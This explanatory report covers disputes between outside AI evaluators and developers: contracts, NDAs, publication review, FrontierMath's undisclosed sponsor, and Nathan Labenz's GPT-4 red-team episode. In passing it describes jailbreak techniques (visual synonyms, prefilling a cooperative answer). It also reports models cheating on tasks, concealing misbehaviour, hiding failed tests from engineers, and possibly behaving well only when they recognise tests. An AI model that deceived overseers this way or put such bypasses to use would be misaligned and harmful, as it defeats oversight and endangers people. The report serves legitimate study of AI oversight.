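# When outside AI evaluators disagree with the developers who hire them

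## Who tests AI for developers, and where their judgments can conflict

Developers, the companies that build AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their models for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and errors, and bring in outsiders for part of that work. These outsiders include university chemists who contribute a few hours, nonprofit research groups and large pools of hourly workers. A contracted evaluator is an outside person or organisation, never another AI model, that tests a developer's models under a paid or unpaid agreement. Sometimes an evaluator comes to think the developer is wrong to want something done, released or kept quiet.

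The developer has the stronger position in any such conflict. It holds the model and therefore controls what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and what the results mean, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. Evaluators do not gain that authority just by taking part in a test. The issue has become more pressing since September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator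 (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Three kinds of contracted evaluator

Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm so the developer can find and fix the weakness. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a case involving the image generator DALL-E. Testers got around its block on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

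Many red-teamers are individual experts. OpenAI hired about 50 of them in 2022 to test GPT-4 before releasing the language model in March 2023. Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent and then a place to make it. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only African tester, got it to give prejudiced answers about particular groups. Other individuals earn money only if they succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got past the model's safeguards on all ten test questions. Some testers take part for prestige or free use of the model.

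A developer can get rid of an individual red-teamer without dismissing them. When OpenAI (2023) advertised for a standing network of testers, it told applicants that it would choose members for each project and that the work might take five hours a year. The company could therefore stop contacting a member who caused trouble, and the member would have no way of knowing why.

Evaluation organisations do longer and more systematic work. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that there are only a few dozen in the world, according to NPR. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra and narrowed the scope of its work, but got only four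 days. According to a voluntary standard for such evaluations, they often need 20 business days or more. Some evaluators also think that testing just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm.

Some tests require a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because testers learn little about how much a model could teach someone if it declines every question about pathogens. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that biology experts tried their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and scored how much the answers would help a novice.

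Evaluation organisations are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, that never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do unaided, relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with developers. These organisations are harder to replace than a single red-teamer because their expertise is scarce. But a developer can spread its work among several of them on different terms, as OpenAI did with four in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

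Raters are by far the most numerous. They score, correct or label a model's answers to set instructions, and some of them also red-team. Their employer is usually a vendor, a company that supplies contract workers to developers, and often another firm stands in between. GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, uses at least seven staffing firms besides its own payroll, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group. The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of one year with their employer. Thirty-one percent had lost access to work through a suspension at some point, and most of those had gone without pay while it lasted. (The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it is no random sample.)

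Pay can be much better than that. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarizes reporting by the technology site 404 Media, mentions rates above $50 an hour and projects with more than 10,000 contractors. In a workforce of that size, one person's refusal has little effect. "We're replaceable," a worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

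### Four points of conflict

An evaluator's ethical judgment can conflict with the developer's wishes over the task, the release of the model, the publication of findings, and who may be told about those findings. The four examples that follow are invented.

A vendor might assign a rater to spend all day writing convincing messages from a recruiter for a violent group, so that the developer can train its model to refuse them. The rater might accept the purpose and still think it wrong to write such messages. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work in real red-teaming, where testers play a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist and work out what that person would try.

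An evaluation organisation might find that a model gives beginners workable help with growing a dangerous virus. If the developer then adds a filter and judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can release the model even if the organisation considers the filter too weak. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable.

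An evaluator's draft report might describe a model that hid failed tests from the engineers using it, and the developer might want the passage removed because it would reveal how the company trains its models. Both sides may be right about the facts. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

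An evaluator may want to warn the people affected by a problem rather than publish it. For example, a red-teamer might discover that a medical chatbot already in use gives some patients lethal dosage advice, and want to warn a regulator and the hospitals that bought the chatbot. If the red-teamer has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing the developer's confidential information, it may prohibit telling hospitals as well as newspapers.

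### Possible responses and their risks

An evaluator who objects can comply, negotiate, decline, escalate, disclose or leave, and may try several of these in turn.

Evaluators who comply with a developer despite disagreeing keep their income and access, but have the decision on their conscience. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code, in people whose job requires them to be good at imagining cruelty. An organisation that complies may also lend its name to a release it thought unsafe.

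Evaluators can negotiate for a different task, more time, a stronger safeguard or the return of a deleted paragraph, but they risk conceding more than they notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how evaluators, who need good relations with developers to see the next model, may avoid or soften critical findings without being asked. A 2026 investigation of a security incident at OpenAI provides some direct evidence of this pressure. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stood by their findings. But they also said, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

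Declining means refusing a task, or refusing to endorse a conclusion, while staying in the role. The consequences depend heavily on who refuses. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for disturbing content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose the job if they didn't sign, and one worker at the vendor Telus feared that opting out would leave no tasks at all. When an evaluation organisation declines a test, a less careful organisation may run it instead, or the test may not happen.

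Escalating means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more authority, such as the developer's board or a government body. The evaluator has to find such a person, be free to speak to them, and accept that the staff who arrange the next round of testing may resent it. Raters are furthest from anyone with that authority. Their team lead works for a vendor that wants to keep the developer as a customer, so the developer may never hear of the concern.

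Evaluators who go to the press or the public may breach their contracts and lose all access, and raters may lose their jobs, possibly along with their colleagues. In April 2026 the vendor Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. One of them told Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that Sama had blamed a Swedish newspaper's exposé of Meta's smart glasses and searched for the people who leaked. Although the layoffs are documented, their connection to the leak comes from the worker's account. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for protection from retaliation.

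An evaluator who leaves loses any influence over the work and may still not be free to speak about it. OpenAI, for example, warned its red-team applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely.

Contractors can also respond covertly. One who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and had felt guilty about the work at the start. The summary in International Business Times doesn't make clear whether guilt was the motive. Deliberately bad ratings spoil the data, and the developer doesn't learn that anyone objects.

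### Ethical objections, technical disagreements and pay disputes

An ethical objection is a claim that some act would be wrong, such as performing the task, releasing the model or hiding the finding. A technical disagreement is about what is true or how to measure it, and a pay dispute is about what the developer or vendor owes. A rough test is what would resolve the dispute. Better data should settle a technical disagreement and back pay should settle a pay dispute, but a person with an ethical objection would still object even with perfect data and a generous salary.

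The disagreement in the outside review of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, looks purely technical. OpenAI had estimated the worst that a malicious user could achieve by training the model further, and it invited outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations they sent over several weeks and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone thought the company was behaving wrongly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a dispute mainly about working conditions and pay, in which a freelance rater's client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

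Most cases raise more than one kind of concern. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video for forbidden content when the video might last three hours. That complaint is about wages, accuracy, and what viewers will see if the rater guesses. SecureBio had four days to measure the risk, which raises the technical question of whether anyone can do so in that time and the ethical question of whether an evaluator should put its name to the result.

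When a worker's objection mixes financial and ethical concerns, a company can exploit this by treating the whole objection as a grievance about money. That inference is poor, because the same worker can evidently have both concerns. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial obligations and 74% worried about AI's part in spreading disinformation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% had both worries, though a worry is still far from an objection.

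### Why the public record is skewed

Nearly everything known about these conflicts comes from evaluators who spoke out, developers that chose to publish, or journalists with anonymous sources. Conflicts that the parties settle privately leave no public record, as when a tester raises a concern, the developer changes the filter, and an NDA covers both. Researchers cannot easily fill this gap. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research arm, note that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams and that companies have little incentive to disclose their practices. Research based on public documents also misses poorly documented cases. Adan and colleagues, in their study of African evaluation projects, could include only those with enough documentation to analyse.

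The public record omits cases in which a developer quietly accepted an evaluator's objection, which makes developers look more stubborn than they are. It also omits cases in which an evaluator dropped an objection, softened a paragraph or was not invited back, which makes the relationship between the two look healthier than it is. Outsiders can't tell which kind of case is more common. The known cases probably also overrepresent people with something to fall back on, such as a university post, a public following or a union.

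The number of publicly known conflicts can't show how often conflicts occur. If ten are public, the total could be a dozen or thousands. A developer with no known conflicts may have had none or may have kept them all private.

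## What the contracts allow an objecting evaluator to do

An evaluator who wants to raise an objection outside the developer first has to check their contract. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but in November 2025 OpenAI published clauses from its agreements with pre-deployment assessors with its account of external testing.

The clauses come from more than one agreement. Two of the three refer to the outside evaluator as a "Supplier" and share defined terms, so they may belong to a single contract. The third refers to a "Researcher" and uses different terms. The researcher clause leaves an objecting evaluator noticeably more freedom than the supplier clauses do, but OpenAI presents all three as illustrations and doesn't reveal which evaluators signed which version.

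### What counts as confidential

The supplier clauses make almost everything about the job confidential. They cover anything the evaluator learns through the work about OpenAI's products, technology, research or business, even if nobody at OpenAI handed it over. They also cover the evaluator's work product, so notes, scores and draft reports are confidential as soon as they exist. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator who thinks they are too restrictive can't show them to a journalist.

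The evaluator must keep all this in strict confidence and may use it only to work for OpenAI. (A separate clause gives back some rights for research.)

These limits don't apply to information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show they already had, or that they receive from someone with the right to share it. An evaluator may therefore discuss a finding that someone else leaks, but an evaluator who leaks a finding still owes OpenAI confidentiality, even after the finding becomes widely known.

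The researcher clause has similar exceptions and adds one for information an organisation develops independently, through people who never had access to OpenAI's confidential material. A large enough organisation could keep some staff away from an unreleased model and have them test the public version later. It would need records to prove it had done so.

### What needs OpenAI's permission

Publication review is a developer's right to read, and sometimes approve, an evaluator's text before publication. The supplier clauses give the developer a strong form of this right. They let evaluators use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, but only non-commercially and without revealing confidential information that OpenAI hasn't cleared. Evaluators also need written approval before any "publication or disclosure", a phrase broad enough to include a private email.

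Unreleased models and all their outputs are confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so releasing it can end the confidentiality. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot of a model. If OpenAI gives an evaluator a helpful-only version and later releases a version with safeguards, the helpful-only version is still unreleased.

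The researcher clause lets evaluators publish results from a publicly available version in a non-commercial or academic publication without approval, but they need approval for results from any other version. Their duty of confidentiality also ends two years after a piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which they must protect for as long as the information remains a trade secret. The supplier clauses that OpenAI published have no such time limit.

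### A warning about an unreleased model

Suppose that in March an evaluation organisation finds that a helpful-only version of an unreleased OpenAI model helps beginners grow a dangerous virus, as in the earlier example. OpenAI plans to release the model with a filter in May. The organisation thinks the filter is too weak and wants to warn hospitals and public health officials.

Under the published clauses, the organisation can say whatever it likes to anyone at OpenAI before the release. It can also repeat public information, such as earlier studies of what models know about virology. It needs written approval to tell the hospitals what it found in March, whichever version of the contract it signed. Even saying only that it disagrees with OpenAI about a forthcoming model would probably breach the supplier clauses, since it learned about the model through the work. The clauses restrict disclosure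 to a health ministry as much as to a newspaper, although some laws override NDAs for reports to certain authorities.

Since the model's public release in May, the researcher clause has let the organisation test it and publish the results in a non-commercial paper without asking. If its staff get past the filter, the paper will contain the warning, and once it is out they can discuss its contents with any hospital. But they still need approval to publish the March result from the helpful-only version, which made the organisation worry about relying on a filter. If they can't get past the filter, that result is the only evidence they have for the warning.

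The supplier clauses require the organisation to get written approval to publish its contracted work, both before and after the release. New tests of the public model might not count as contracted work, but OpenAI didn't publish the definition that would settle this. An evaluator with no contract doesn't need this approval, but sees only what the public sees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's 2025 assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as having no company involvement.

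After two years, the researcher clause would let the organisation publish the March result unless it counted as a trade secret. OpenAI might argue that the behaviour of a model without safeguards is a trade secret, and the organisation would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit. An organisation that signed the supplier clauses would still need approval to publish.

Models change so fast that a warning delayed by two years would also be badly out of date. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven months later, using a newer set of tasks, METR (2026) got about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it doesn't regard this figure as reliable because the model cheated so often.

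Under the researcher clause, the organisation may disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception covers only disclosure that the law compels, so an organisation that wants to volunteer its concerns to an official can't rely on it.

### What the published clauses leave open

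The published clauses contain no right to refuse a task, no route for escalation and no exception for whistleblowing. The full contracts may well contain all three. OpenAI chose the published passages to explain publication and confidentiality, and a right to decline work would normally appear elsewhere.

The clauses also don't specify how quickly OpenAI must respond to a draft or on what grounds it may reject one. If OpenAI took two months to consider a draft containing an urgent warning about a model due out in six weeks, the public wouldn't see the warning until after the release, even if OpenAI never refused permission.

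### Why OpenAI reviews drafts, and how it has done so

OpenAI says it reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. It argues that NDAs let it share non-public material that assessors need, and says it wants them to publish as much as they can without exposing its secrets. As examples, it cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after its review.

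The argument that NDAs protect secrets has some force. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators with deep access could learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They list NDAs among the protections that could persuade developers to give evaluators more access than they usually get, which is limited and often lasts days rather than weeks. But they also want to protect developers from reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public. A broad NDA covers both instructions for bypassing a safeguard and the embarrassing finding that it is easy to bypass.

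Checking the facts can also turn into a dispute about conclusions. In the virus example, OpenAI might consider "the filter is too weak" a factual error, while the organisation considers it the main finding. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results doesn't help much, because the organisation could receive its full fee and still be refused permission to publish.

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under such terms. After some confusion about whether it was an auditor, METR explained that it had not audited either model. The work was "all under NDA", and METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would influence the decision to release. In the case of GPT-4, METR's testers couldn't train the model further and never had access to the final version. If they had objected to the release,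 they could have told only OpenAI.

By 2025 METR was publishing its own reports, subject to approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

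Readers have less to judge an evaluation by when they can't see the developer's assurances. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on assertions by OpenAI that METR had not verified and could only summarise. On one of its assumptions, about how much further OpenAI's models might improve within six months, METR told readers only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

A footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report gives the fullest description of OpenAI's power over what METR could publish. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned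 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this right to hide bad news in that case. It approved a report in which METR found more cheating than it had detected in any public model tested with the same setup, and noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is decent evidence of restraint, but METR's overall conclusions about GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were all fairly reassuring, so they don't show how OpenAI would respond if an evaluator called a release unsafe in a draft. It is also a little odd for communications staff to review a text if the only purpose is to catch technical secrets. If OpenAI did abandon the informal understanding, an objecting evaluator would probably have little to enforce.

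### Terms at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic began with similar terms. In 2025 it asked METR to review a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR signed a mutual NDA, and Anthropic read METR's review before publication but didn't change it (METR, 2025). Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate, as long as METR revealed nothing confidential.

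A developer's right to review an evaluator's text doesn't always prevent the evaluator from publishing criticism. METR's review lists many disagreements with Anthropic, several of which METR rated as significant. For example, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that Opus 4 behaved well in safety tests because the model recognised them as tests.

Some of the most useful criticism happened in private. Anthropic had told METR that its training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its full checklist, however.

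Confidentiality can also isolate an evaluator from their colleagues. Only a small team at METR could see Anthropic's draft at first, and the rest of the core staff gained access later. Under its own policy, METR also sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive in silos within the organisation (METR, 2026). This is sensible security, but a tester who doubts a developer's decision may not be free to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

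In October 2026, Anthropic began sorting outside evaluators into three levels, with different terms for each. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level so far.

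An objector's position at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on their level. If SecureBio found a biological danger that Anthropic dismissed, it would need the company's permission to publish the finding, while METR would not. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove specified kinds of information from them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

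Redactions can still remove important evidence from a published report. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR acknowledging that the redactions included some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. The redacted material also included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could publish a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, but readers couldn't check all of the reasoning behind it.

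METR obtained looser terms when it ran a project of its own. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent the participating companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, explicitly not to ask for approval. The companies could redact their own non-public information, and METR told readers about redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through, which gave it another way to put pressure on METR. OpenAI could also redact information in the 2026 investigation of a security incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

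Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable clauses. Google disclosed that it paid the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, gave them a number of weeks and let them design their own tests. Those terms don't show what the groups could publish if they objected.

Industry guidance doesn't settle what an objecting evaluator may do either. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, describes how the forum's members use outside assessors. It recommends that assessors keep to confidentiality agreements and show that they can handle sensitive material before receiving it, and that developers provide only the minimum information necessary. The report lists independence of judgment as a mark of a good assessment, but contains no terms for who may publish the results or what happens if the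 two sides disagree. An assessor who followed all of its advice and concluded that a release was dangerous could therefore still not know whether they were allowed to tell anyone. The report leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. AEF-1, a separate voluntary standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

METR and SecureBio knew which developer they were dealing with, but many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not. FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up of difficult, previously unpublished mathematics problems. The mathematicians were writing a test rather than testing a model, but they faced the same ethical question of whether to contribute to a developer's work.

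OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the clarification.

The arrangement became controversial after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, whereas Epoch had reported scores below 2% for earlier models. OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day. An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told contributors about this support, as Fortune (2025) reported.

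More than 60 mathematicians had helped to create the problems. The Decoder, relaying the contractor's post, reported that they didn't know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, and that most had expected Epoch alone to use their work. They had signed NDAs, but those covered only the problems. The mathematicians were free to discuss the sponsor, but most of them had no idea that there was one. (Epoch had in fact told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it.)

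The contractor, who posts as "Meemi", argued that people should know whether their work might help make AI more capable before deciding to take part. Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, reported that six contributors told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part. That account is second-hand, through Hong's post on X and a summary by AiNews, and six people are a small share of the contributors. Still, someone who objects to helping a particular company can't turn down the work if nobody tells them who the client is.

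Some critics also worried about how OpenAI would use the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Critics replied that a developer could still benefit by testing many trial versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score. An OpenAI researcher responded that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all.

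Besiroglu apologised and partly blamed the contract, saying it had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI later described the restriction more narrowly. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, had asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November, and had received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the contract had not prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it doesn't explain why so many of the mathematicians didn't know that one was involved. Epoch accepted that its communication with them should have been better.

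Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually about their concerns. Ownership of the existing problems didn't change. Epoch can test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including another evaluator who wants to check a score.

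## Individual testers who broke with OpenAI over GPT-4 and Sora

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz, an unpaid tester, from the GPT-4 red team for talking to outsiders. He had also taken his worries about the company's safety work to a member of its board. He told the story a year later in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, days after the board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He gave a longer version on his podcast, which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours rebroadcast with a new interview. This is his own account, and he doesn't name the staff, friends or board member involved, or quote the terms he had agreed to.

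### Two months with GPT-4

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model that became GPT-4 because the company was a customer known for useful feedback. Labenz was soon using the model instead of web search and preferred it to seeing a doctor. In a customer interview, OpenAI staff asked him whether it might be useful in knowledge work. He thought they had badly underestimated it. He asked to join a safety review if there was one, and they invited him to the red team.

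Labenz dropped his other work and tested the model for about 80 hours a week for two months. He later heard that OpenAI was paying other testers, but nobody there had mentioned pay to him and he never asked. By his count, the team had about 30 members, half of them active, and most had little skill in getting good answers from a language model. OpenAI gave them little guidance, but it did tell them not to run benchmarks. Labenz admits he skirted this rule by typing in benchmark questions one at a time.

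The first version Labenz tested was a helpful-only model. He posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down, and after a few exchanges the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI, naming them and giving a reason for each. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version and told the testers to expect it to refuse every unsafe category of request. It refused when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible. But when he asked again and wrote the first few words of a cooperative answer himself, the model continued from there and helped. OpenAI staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he offered them screenshots.

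Labenz still supported the release of GPT-4. He expected it to do far more good than harm, and he thought it too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, even without safeguards. But he worried about its successors. He thought that OpenAI produced a new model about every 18 months, and that its models were gaining ability faster than the company was learning to control them. He warned that the next one might be too dangerous to release.

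He then asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 had to meet before release, and what the company would do if it couldn't control later models. In the podcast version, staff told him they had a plan but couldn't share it. He says he was asking only whether a reasonable plan existed, not about training methods or the size of the model. They politely replied that this was outside the programme's scope.

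### The appeal to the board

Labenz told the staff that they had put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt obliged to tell someone above them. As he remembers it, they neither encouraged nor forbade this. He hadn't yet decided whether to approach someone inside OpenAI or outside it.

He first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who he thought might know more about OpenAI's plans. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, so he gave them one. They shared his concern and advised him to speak to the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI, and to take the matter no further for now. One of the friends put him in touch with a board member.

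Labenz had expected the director to know GPT-4 about as well as he did, but the director had never used it, and had only seen a demonstration and heard that it was strong. Labenz recalls the director being confident of getting access if they wanted it, though he concedes that his memory may have changed from going over the conversation so often. He urged the director to try the model and find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up with its abilities. The director thanked him and agreed to look into it.

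Soon afterwards, the red-team staff called Labenz to a video meeting and ended his participation because they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI. Another red-teamer, whom he had also consulted, had reported him. Labenz believes this person feared that spreading news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. If so, the informant, like Labenz, was acting on an ethical judgment.

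When the director asked questions, OpenAI's team said that Labenz could not be trusted. The director then wrote to Labenz that he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that OpenAI would handle the matter internally from then on. Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait.

### What OpenAI, other testers and the directors have said

Labenz himself reports OpenAI's explanation that he had seen one early moment in a longer process. Other testers' experience partly supports this. Murgia describes testing that lasted six months and involved more people than Labenz counted. Many of the testers she interviewed thought OpenAI had assessed the model's safety rigorously. Lauren Kahn, who examined military cyberattacks, found that the model's answers became considerably safer during the testing. But these testers had spent far less time on the model than Labenz, and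 they spoke after its release, when they could judge the finished product, whereas Labenz had been asking about a plan that nobody would show him.

Labenz's opinion of OpenAI improved within weeks. At the end of November 2022 the company launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested, and he tried his old red-team prompts on it. People found ways around its safeguards on the first day, but they had to work harder than he had. He emailed OpenAI to say how pleased he was. In a later message he warned that if the company showed testers something alarming and told them nothing, some would become radicalised. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

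By August 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling much more capable AI, and had committed to independent audits. Labenz wrote that month that he could hardly imagine a better situation, given how seriously the heads of the leading developers took the risks. He now thought he had been wrong to fear in 2022 that OpenAI was being negligent.

His opinion had become more mixed by 2025, when he interviewed the former OpenAI director Helen Toner for The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. He told her that the company had disappointed him many times since the red team, and at times scared him, while at other times it had reassured him a great deal. He also still thought it had once asked too much secrecy of him. (Labenz mentioned that the two had last spoken while he was on the red team and she was on the board. That doesn't establish that she was the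 director in his story.)

Former directors have since described a board that knew little about what the company was doing, though their remarks aren't about Labenz. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). In a longer extract in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she added that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two years later, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had been used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified about Altman's resistance to oversight. In The Mendocino Voice's (2026) summary of her testimony, she said the nonprofit structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

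*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022, around the time of Labenz's appeal, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's 2024 remarks by pointing out, among other things, that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That is evidence of staff support for Altman, but it is irrelevant to what the directors knew about safety.

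Labenz took the launch of ChatGPT as proof that OpenAI was being careful, while Toner gave it as an example of how little the board was told. Both could be right, since starting with the weaker model was cautious and the directors still hadn't heard about the launch. But the director who took over Labenz's concern would have had to rely on the same management for information to investigate it.

Labenz doubts that his appeal had much to do with Altman's firing and thinks it may have planted a seed at most. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, noted that nearly everyone involved denied that the firing was about a specific disagreement over safety.

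### Whether Labenz broke a confidence

The conversation with the director does not seem to have been a breach of confidentiality. The board oversaw the company and its directors had to keep its secrets, so the information stayed within OpenAI. Toner told Labenz in 2025, well over a year after she had left the board, that her duty of confidentiality still applied. Labenz had also warned the staff that he meant to take the matter further. Managers may dislike a volunteer going over their heads, but these managers had already declined to discuss the question, and a board needs other sources to check what managers tell it.

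Labenz first described the unreleased model to friends who had no role at OpenAI. Under the clauses the company published in 2025, he would have needed written permission to do so. His own terms may have been looser, but he has said that he couldn't talk to anyone, so he evidently knew the work was secret.

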